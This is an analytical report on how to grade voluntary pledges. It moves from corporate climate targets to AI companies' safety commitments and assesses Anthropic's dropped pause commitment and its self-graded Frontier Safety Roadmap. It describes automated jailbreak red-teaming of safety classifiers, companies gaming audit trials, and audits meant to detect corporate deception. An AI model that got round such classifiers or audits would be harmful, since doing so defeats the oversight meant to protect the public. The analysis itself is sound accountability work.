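*Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, 2023) rated countries' targets on a shorter list of criteria: whether the target was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether existing policies had already put emissions on a downward path for the next decade. The EU met all three and got a "higher confidence" rating. About 90% of the targets were rated "lower" or "much lower".

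These ratings make a large difference to climate forecasts. The researchers' median estimate was 2.6°C of warming by 2100 under current policies alone. It fell to 2.4°C if countries also met the higher-confidence targets, and to 1.9°C if they met all their net-zero targets, including the lower-confidence ones.

The criteria for plans and current policies correspond to the test for people and money. Legal force corresponds roughly to the test of whether failure has consequences, since a government can't abandon a law as easily as a press release. A company can't pass a law, but it could sign a loan agreement that raises its interest rate if it misses the target.

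Rogelj and colleagues couldn't check their ratings against outcomes, because most of the targets aren't due for decades. Their question about current policies is still useful, because it concerns what a country is already doing. The equivalent question for a company is whether it has started the work.

### How should an outsider count the results?

An outsider should start with every goal the company has ever published and keep all of them in the denominator. Suppose the furniture maker has published 20 goals:

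| Outcome | Goals | Share of all goals |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 9 | 45% |
| Partly met | 2 | 10% |
| Missed | 2 | 10% |
| Withdrawn | 3 | 15% |
| Due, but outcome unknown | 2 | 10% |
| Open (not yet due) | 2 | 10% |

The company could advertise an 82% success rate by counting only the nine goals it met and the two it missed. It has met 45% of the goals on the full list, or 55% if it also met the two whose outcomes are unknown. An outsider should report the 45–55% range alongside the other categories.

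Open goals stay in the total because a company could otherwise improve its rate by postponing goals it was about to miss. UBS, for example, moved a deadline from 2025 to 2035. Under this rule, the 2025 version counts as withdrawn and the 2035 version as a new, open goal.

The rule is a little harsh on a company that replaces a goal with a harder one, as Finnair did, according to Columbia News Service, so the list should show what replaced each withdrawn goal. If the figures exist, the outsider can also grade the old goal on its original terms, as Jiang and colleagues did for companies that had stopped reporting on absolute targets.

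"Partly met" needs a strict definition, or companies will use it for every miss. It fits when a goal has separate parts and the company has finished only some of them, such as replacing the boilers but not the lorries. If the goal is a single number and the company falls short, the goal is missed, and the list should show how much the company delivered. A goal completed late is also missed, but the list should give the completion date so that readers can decide whether the delay matters.

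Counting missed targets separately from targets with no reported outcome protects companies as well as readers. The NewClimate Institute, citing the study of 2020 targets, referred to 400 companies that had missed or abandoned their targets, but only 88 had reported a miss. The rest had stopped reporting on their targets, and of those whose emissions the researchers could check, more than a third had met them.

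### Does strict grading reward easy goals?

If outsiders grade only delivery, a company does best by promising what it was going to do anyway. Outsiders can avoid rewarding this by grading ambition separately. In the earlier example, the furniture maker cut its emissions by 11% under a 10% target and by 25% under a 30% target. The easy target would get "low ambition, met" and the hard one "high ambition, missed, 83% delivered". Combining the two grades into one score would serve neither a climate campaigner, who would prefer the company with the hard target, nor a customer who has to plan around the company's promises and might prefer the one with the easy target.

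Outsiders should judge how ambitious a goal is when the company announces it, because once the result is known, a missed goal tends to look ambitious and a met goal tends to look easy. They can compare the goal with what the problem requires, with competitors' goals or with the company's own recent trend. The trend is the best way to spot an easy goal. If emissions are already falling by 3% a year, a promise to cut them by 2% a year requires nothing new.

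The NewClimate Institute argues that companies currently get recognition for setting ambitious-sounding targets, while few people check whether they meet them.

A bold promise can be as reliable as a modest one. *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, 2022) used experts' assessments of national pledges and found that the countries with the boldest pledges also had the most credible ones. The quality of political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor. Experts' opinions of countries are only indirect evidence about companies, but Jiang and colleagues found that ambitious corporate targets failed no more often than modest ones.

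Companies could also publish the odds they give themselves of meeting each goal. If the furniture maker sets ten difficult goals and gives itself an even chance of meeting each, five successes would be about what it predicted. An outsider could then criticise it for overconfidence without discouraging ambition. The company also couldn't claim after a miss that the goal was only an aspiration.

### Which tests carry over to AI safety?

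Climate targets are an imperfect guide to AI companies' safety goals. Safety, unlike emissions, has no agreed unit. AI goals often run for months instead of decades, some details have to stay secret, and each company's choices depend partly on what its rivals do. There are also very few companies to study. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12, including Anthropic, that have published frameworks for managing severe risks from advanced AI.

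The tests for a fixed pass mark, public changes and published verdicts apply unchanged to an AI safety roadmap, because none of them depends on a common unit of measurement. Short deadlines help, since the people who set a goal will probably still be there when it falls due. But verdicts should come sooner. SBTi allows 12 months after a five-year target, and the same proportion of a six-month goal would be about five weeks.

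An AI company's pass mark may need to include more than a date, because a safeguard has to be ready before the AI model that needs it. If a company releases the model in March and finishes the safeguard in June, it may have met its deadline and still left people unprotected for three months. The company should therefore specify which release or capability the safeguard has to precede. Timing matters less for a carbon pledge, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage whether a factory emits it in March or June.

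For an AI company, the test for people and money should also cover computing power, which safety work may need. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. They think this would cost relatively little and make the company more accountable.

Requiring a result is much harder than requiring an activity. If nobody steals an AI model for a year, the company may have good security, or nobody may have seriously tried. The company could promise a result in a trial, for example that an outside team with a fixed budget will fail to steal a dummy file within four weeks. That is better than promising to "invest in security", but the company might learn to pass the trial without becoming much safer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and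 keep companies from gaming them.

Carbon accounting has a milder version of this problem. A common unit hasn't been enough to make net-zero claims comparable within an industry. IIASA describes a proposal for industry-specific rules that would make them comparable.

The test of whether a pledge covers the main source of harm is hard to apply to AI. The furniture maker can calculate what share of its total emissions its target covers, but there is no such inventory for AI, and experts disagree about which dangers are greatest. Brundage and colleagues list four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction. An outsider can use the list to spot a missing subject, but not to calculate how much of the danger a goal addresses. A more practical check is to compare the company's goals with its own published account of its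 risks, and ask why any major risk has no goal.

### Confidential access for a checker

If an AI company published all its defences against theft, thieves could read them. Brundage and colleagues propose letting independent auditors see this material in confidence and publish their conclusions. A few auditors could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and AI tools could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

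The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on information from the company. At the second level, which the researchers recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now an AI company can pass this test only in part.

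Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient reviewer, and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry. They call for other ways of paying auditors. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and might benefit from more auditing, but the Gujarat experiment supports their concern about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

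Audit findings on AI can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state its assumptions and expire when an important assumption no longer holds. An outsider should therefore check when an audit was done and which version of the system it covered.

An outsider should also check whether anyone besides the AI company can trigger a review. According to Williams and Freund, the policy Anthropic published in February 2026 requires an independent reviewer to examine a risk report only if the model meets a very high bar for capability and Anthropic decides that its redactions to the report are significant.

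### When rivals affect the promise

The hardest test to apply to an AI safety roadmap is whether the company loses something if it fails. When the furniture maker emits a tonne less, the climate usually benefits whatever its competitors do. Anthropic argues that an AI company that slows down alone may let less responsible companies take the lead, and Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. Banks faced a weaker version of this problem when each departure from their climate alliance made staying less attractive.

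Rivalry makes it more important to state exit conditions clearly. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also allowed it to loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But this condition was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund report that many people appear to have taken the company's commitment to pause as binding. An AI company should put such a condition next to the promise and say who will decide whether a rival has triggered it, and on what evidence.

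Penalties can also distort the judgements that trigger them. Under Anthropic's older policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Emissions totals are less open to this distortion, though companies can still choose favourable methods. For AI goals, it seems safer to penalise companies for hiding failures or withdrawing goals outside the stated conditions than for every honest miss.

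Missed AI safety goals are easier to notice because there are so few companies, whereas journalists seldom noticed missed climate targets. One person could read every safety goal from a dozen AI companies and check each deadline. But a dozen companies are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the 61% rate for climate targets that ran for several years is a poor substitute.

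## Have AI companies kept their earlier voluntary safety commitments?

AI companies have kept some of their earlier safety commitments, broken others and withdrawn at least one of the most important. Nobody can calculate a fair success rate, because many of the promises had no deadline or clear standard for success, and companies would have done much of the promised work out of public view.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

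| Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities | Partly, from published test results |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Hardly, because most of it is confidential |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | Hardly, because the details could help thieves |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes |
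| Mark AI-made images and audio | Yes |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | Yes |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | Partly, but the wording is vague |
| Help solve society's greatest challenges | Hardly, because almost any project would count |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so companies promised nothing about weaker models. The September text covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best.

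### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements. A company got a point only if it had published the evidence itself, so leaks and news reports didn't count.

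The average score was 53%, or 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got no points. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the study's abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but the individual company scores are consistent with 17%.

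A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well without saying so. That would break no promise, since the companies hadn't agreed to describe their security in public. But some disclosure is clearly possible, because each of the three available points went to at least one company. Anthropic, for example, said it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

Some of the scores are too generous. Half of the companies made no image or audio models but still got all four points for marking AI-made content. Without those four indicators, such a company with 11 out of 30 points (37%) would have 7 out of 26 (27%). The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

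The 53% therefore measures how much evidence companies published, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done on each commitment six months after making it. Companies could also explain in these reports what they changed because of the promise, which can't be determined from the scores. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect the gap arose because the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Climate researchers found the same selection problem among companies that set emissions targets.

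### The promises made at Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made promises that were easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories. They agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain what they would do if a model reached it, and publish a safety framework. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

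Publishing a framework is the simplest of these promises to grade. By November 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight that hadn't.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, seven of which signed the Seoul commitments. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, but Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, still had not in 2026.

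Mistral received the lowest overall grade in the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) includes the company's reply that the index penalised open models. Mistral releases its models' weights, so customers decide how to adapt them and can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair reason to judge its safeguards differently from those of a company that runs its models itself, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it agreed to publish. Mistral may have an unpublished one, since it has also signed an EU code that requires companies to give regulators a framework.

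Publishing a framework fulfills only part of the promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found nothing in xAI's framework that linked crossing a risk threshold to a decision about releasing the model. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. The institute's index listed only two of the five companies' frameworks, Anthropic's and Meta's, as substantially implemented, and for Anthropic's it cited the company's own survey response.

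### What the newer scorecards measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at what the 12 published frameworks commit companies to, scoring each on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The median score was 18%, which may partly reflect how new the field is. A company that copied the best practices from across the 12 frameworks would still have scored only 54%, though that is three times the median.

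| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Evidence up to | December 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
| What it grades | Published evidence on the White House commitments | Contents of safety frameworks | Safety practices in general |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | Grades from seven experts, using 37 indicators |
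| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

None of these figures measures how often companies kept their promises. Anthropic's 34% means that its framework contained about a third of what Stelling and colleagues looked for. A company could score highly for a detailed framework that it ignored, and a low score could reflect a short framework that the company followed fully.

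The Future of Life Institute's grades cover more of what companies do, but they depend more on judgement. Its experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risks and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks, so Anthropic's lead in both scorecards is less reassuring than two fully independent results would be.

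Stelling and colleagues found that companies had made some commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's change is the best documented of these. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the policy required stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't provide that protection, it would pause.

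The company delivered part of this. It activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025 and says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests. It also disclosed lapses that outsiders might never have found. Its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists several from October 2024, including a round of tests finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

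But Anthropic sometimes relaxed its requirements around the time it had to meet them. After running tests late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the stronger safeguards, it decided that its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision and published a marked-up copy, which made the change easy to find.

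On 24 February 2026 the company removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and government action on AI safety had been slow.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that more capable models would need. A report by RAND, a research organisation, had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

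Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces regular risk reports and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

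Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it as correcting a design mistake. He argued that nobody understands AI's risks well enough to write good binding rules years ahead, and that bad ones divert staff from more useful safety work. He said ambitious but achievable goals could motivate the company better, because missing them would embarrass its leaders. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

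The argument about embarrassment is the least certain part of this defence. Companies that missed climate targets rarely suffered for it, although far more people are watching AI companies.

### Was the change honest, and was it right?

Williams and Freund, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, were critical at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic if it couldn't provide the required safeguards: pause and fall behind, use the old policy's escape clause and argue that its models added little risk, or drop the commitment openly. They preferred the third because the second would have rewarded Anthropic for playing down the danger. They also noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards.

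Their main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They thought this mattered less than it might seem, since they had never expected the company to pause. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The retreats reported by the Future of Life Institute are consistent with that fear, but Anthropic's change can't be the only cause, because Stelling and colleagues had already found several companies judging their risks relative to competitors' in December 2025, two months before it.

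Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy said "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the commitment, but objected that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. Mowshowitz thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the right decision.

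Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped on its own, and denied that it was making a U-turn. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

Mowshowitz's point about reliance is strong. In terms of the payoff example, Anthropic benefited for more than two years from promising to pause, then withdrew the promise before it had to pause. It did pay for the safeguards it introduced in 2025.

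### A recalibration, a reset or a retreat?

With a changed emissions target, an outsider can compare the tonnes that the old and new versions allow. Here the equivalent is to compare what each policy requires when a new model needs safeguards that Anthropic doesn't yet have:

| Situation | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Adopt the stronger safeguards |
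| Rivals have stronger safeguards | Pause | Try to match them at a similar cost |
| Rivals are close behind but not yet near the threshold | Pause | Keep existing safeguards |
| A rival is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, if it admits the risk and presses for regulation | Keep existing safeguards |

Under the old policy, Anthropic couldn't be the first to cross a threshold without the required safeguards merely because rivals were close behind. Under the new one, it can (third row). That makes the change more than a technical recalibration, even though Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and already had an escape clause.

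The case for a feasibility reset is stronger, because Anthropic named the assumptions that had failed, said which safeguards would remain and published a plan for further work. Jones expects much the same from a company that resets a climate target.

The change can be seen as a strategic retreat because Anthropic dropped the pause without adding another rule that would automatically stop a release. Mowshowitz's second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), points out that the policy has no required gate before deployment. Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, get a veto only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on how little risk Anthropic's model adds to the risk from other companies' models. Both must then approve the risk report, but they can also approve a release that the old policy would have stopped.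 For the most serious risks, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic would presumably judge its own argument.

The policy as a whole is best described as a reset, but dropping the pause commitment was a retreat, because the roadmap and risk reports serve a different purpose and don't replace it. Anthropic was open about the change rather than revising the policy quietly. In a list of the company's past goals, the pause commitment belongs under "withdrawn" and the 2025 safeguards under "met", with a note about the late change to the security standard.

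### What the law can now enforce

As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. But the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. In many frameworks, the company says only that it "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", which would make a violation hard to prove.

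The fine is also small for companies of this size. In the payoff example, announcing a pledge was worth €10 million, so a single $1 million fine wouldn't deter a bluff even if the company were certain to be caught. California would have to find many violations, or bad publicity would have to provide most of the deterrence.

SB 53 may not cover a company's most ambitious promises. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its obligations under SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and EU rules. If California treats that document as the company's official framework, Anthropic could break its Responsible Scaling Policy without risking a fine. Such penalties give any company a reason to limit the enforceable document to promises it is confident it can keep. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic describes its roadmap items as goals rather than commitments in order to avoid violating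 these laws.

The law is clearer about accidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on misuse of its models, but it told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, so here the law requires more than the company had promised.

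The EU AI Act backs companies' policies less directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have legal duties to manage serious risks, and they can show they comply by following a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

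Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, which is large enough to deter empty promises. But the company would be fined for breaking the Act, not for breaking its own promises. A company that ignored its own framework would find it harder to prove that it complied with the Act, but one with an unusually strict framework could break a promise in it and still meet every legal duty.

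US rules may soon become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House has also given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

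## How does a published AI safety roadmap fare under these tests?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause and began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for reducing the risks of its AI models. Anthropic chooses the goals, does the work and grades the results. The roadmap started with eight goals. By late November 2026, Anthropic had marked four as completed and retired one, and the other three were not yet due. Anthropic has been much more open about changes than the companies in Tatlow's climate examples, but no outsider is required to check its grades.

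### The roadmap's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets the rules for the roadmap, and they read the same in the version in force since July:

- The goals should be ambitious but achievable. They are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic will openly grade its progress on them.
- Anthropic can change the goals, but it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't meet them.
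- It will report whether it achieves its goals, set new ones when it does, and keep past roadmaps available.
- It publishes a redacted version. Its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the full one.

Anthropic (2026) says in the roadmap that it removes some material to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. Those are good reasons, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to disclose each redaction in its risk reports, and no such rule applies to the roadmap. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the missing parts are details of the public goals or extra goals.

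Anthropic hopes the roadmap will be a "forcing function", meaning that a public date will push departments to cooperate on work they might otherwise put off. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original 2023 version also had this aim. The policy acknowledges that safety work can conflict with the company's immediate commercial priorities, which is a good reason to want a public date.

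### What Anthropic promised and how it graded itself

The table combines the roadmap's update log with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive that gives the original wording of closed goals. The first eight goals date from February, the next two from April and the last two from October.

| Goal | Original deadline | Changes | Anthropic's verdict | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
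| Select and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed by 2 April | Descriptions of two projects |
| Write a "comprehensive internal report" on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed 29 March | Completion date |
| Share "a set of ambitious policy proposals" on AI risks | 1 July 2026 | None | Completed by 8 July | A policy framework |
| Make measures for upholding Claude's Constitution "more complete and systematic" | 1 October 2026 | One clause reworded in July | Retired 19 October | Account of each part |
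| Match or beat "all of our bug bounty participants" at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October | Results of 24 comparisons |
| Build a system that investigates attacks "with minimal or no human involvement" | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | – |
| Keep "comprehensive, centralized records" of critical AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | – |
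| Achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open | – |
| Complete Phase 1 of a prototype secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | Description of the work |
| Build a prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" in October | Achieved | Description of the prototype |
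| Publish a policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | – |
| Publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | – |

Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models, and its Constitution is a public document describing the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a bug bounty pays outsiders who find one. Provable inference would show that an output came from a particular set of weights, so Anthropic could detect tampering with the model.

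Two of the completed goals may have been slightly late. Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had launched the security projects due on 1 April, and on 8 July that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the policy goal due on 1 July. It didn't say when it finished either one. A week's delay would matter little here, but a completion date would show whether each goal was met on time, as it did for the data-retention report.

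### Red-teaming: a test set in advance

In February, Anthropic set itself a goal for red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. It aimed to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants together. The method would target the classifiers that block dangerous requests, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic would meet the goal if its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

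Anthropic then built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties held between April and September. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic completed the goal almost three months early.

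This is the best-supported grade on the roadmap. Anthropic named the opponent in advance and published the result. It could have lost, and a loss would have looked bad. Comparing the system with the best submission each time was also a harder test than comparing it with the average participant.

In February Anthropic set the general test but not how it would score the findings, and its announcement doesn't explain the scoring. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate ones would be. The results cover only biological weapons classifiers, although the goal mentioned chemical weapons too. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account, which may address some of these problems. For now it is fair to count the goal as met.

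### The security prototype: a later deadline and a missing part

One of the two moonshot projects was a small prototype showing how Anthropic's main work would run under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security. In Phase 1, due on 15 May, Anthropic would list the components it needed and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

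On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September, saying it wanted to use the staff and resources for its broader list of security improvements. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It made this revision openly, before the original deadline had passed, and gave a date, a reason and both deadlines. In July it also published a correction to a typing error in the May version of the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), which had given one deadline as 15 September.

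The change extended Phase 1 from six weeks to about six months. The project fell behind the tighter schedule set in April, but the new deadline was still within the period Anthropic set in February, when it said each project should answer its main open questions within six months.

In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had listed the necessary controls, started introducing them and built prototype environments to test how much they would slow its work. It also planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, despite its doubts in May. In these respects it had gone further than Phase 1 required.

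But it had largely left out physical security "in favor of other work", and it didn't say whether it had finished the analysis of costs and timelines. A strict reader should count the goal as partly met. If the analysis exists, the goal could arguably count as fully met, because Phase 1 didn't clearly require the physical controls, which were part of the wider prototype. The archive labels the project "Completed", without the word "broadly", though the full explanation appears underneath.

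### Claude's Constitution: retired after the deadline

The only alignment goal, which concerned making sure that Claude behaves as intended, had several parts. On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic reported on each:

| Part of the goal | Result reported in October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done |
| Check a sample of training data and rewards against it | Done at first, then no longer routinely |
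| Use interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) in alignment assessments | Done, with evidence in all recent system cards |
| Thoroughly red-team the arguments that models are aligned | Done less extensively than intended |

Anthropic had already reworded the first part in July. Originally it had 90 days from a relevant internal update to publish the new Constitution. Now it has 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the update. Suppose it revised the text on 1 January and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 June. The old deadline would have fallen in early April, and the new one would fall at the end of August. The change is defensible, since no deployed model would follow the new text before June. But Anthropic called it a clarification, even though it can extend the deadline by several months.

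Anthropic stopped the routine data check because it had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later check of another sample found nothing either. The check may have been redundant, or it may not have been sensitive enough. Anthropic could find out by planting training examples that plainly violate the Constitution and seeing whether the check flags them.

Readers can't tell from the label "retired" whether Anthropic met the goal, so it isn't a grade. The deadline had passed, some parts were finished and the red-teaming had fallen short, so the goal was partly met. Still, Anthropic disclosed far more than the companies that let their climate targets disappear. It reported what it had done, admitted that some of the work was less than it had intended, and explained why it stopped the data check.

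The roadmap no longer has a dated alignment goal. Anthropic says it is reflecting on which alignment goals would be most effective. It still plans to keep its public Constitution current, and its policy still includes alignment assessments and adversarial testing among its plans for when AI can automate research.

### Data retention: a goal to write a report

Anthropic has agreed not to retain some customers' data, which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. It promised an internal report on how better retention policies could improve its safeguards. It would then have six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one.

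Anthropic finished the report three days early and announced its decision six days early. It set no new goal, because it was already starting a major project on data retention for some future models and thought other internal processes would keep the work moving. This met the goal's detailed wording, but the goal's summary had said Anthropic would set new goals based on the analysis.

Anthropic clearly met this goal, but the goal was easy. A report that changed nothing would have met it, and outsiders can't read the report to judge its quality. The new goal on the pace of AI development is similarly easy, since Anthropic can meet it by either publishing a proposal or explaining why it didn't, though that flexibility may be sensible for a question the company hasn't settled.

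### Counting the results

Under the counting rule, a postponed goal counts as withdrawn and its new version as a separate goal. The security prototype therefore appears twice, which turns the 12 goals into 13 entries:

| Outcome | Entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | 3 | 23% |
| Completed, but possibly up to a week late | 2 | 15% |
| Partly met | 2 | 15% |
| Missed outright | 0 | 0% |
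| Withdrawn | 1 | 8% |
| Open | 5 | 38% |

Anthropic has met between 23% and 38% of the entries, depending on whether the two uncertain goals were late. The rate is low mainly because so many goals aren't due yet. Anthropic could also accurately say that it completed four of the five original goals it has closed, or 80%, but that leaves out the prototype's missed first deadline and partial result. With so few entries, each one changes the rate by about eight percentage points, so the individual goals are more informative than the overall rate.

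### Applying the eight tests

| Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed pass mark | Mixed | Red-teaming had a clear comparison, but "strong majority" is vague |
| 2. Result, not only activity | Mostly fails | Most goals are to write, build or publish something |
| 3. Main source of harm | Mixed | Most of Anthropic's listed risks have a related goal, but there is no dated alignment goal |
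| 4. People and money | Mixed | Deadlines are close, but the goals have no published budgets |
| 5. Public changes | Passes, with a gap | The log gives dates and reasons |
| 6. Published verdicts | Mostly passes | Every goal that fell due got an update within three weeks |
| 7. Independent check | Fails | Nobody outside has to check the grades |
| 8. Consequences and exit conditions | Mostly fails | Anthropic can change the goals and risks mainly embarrassment |

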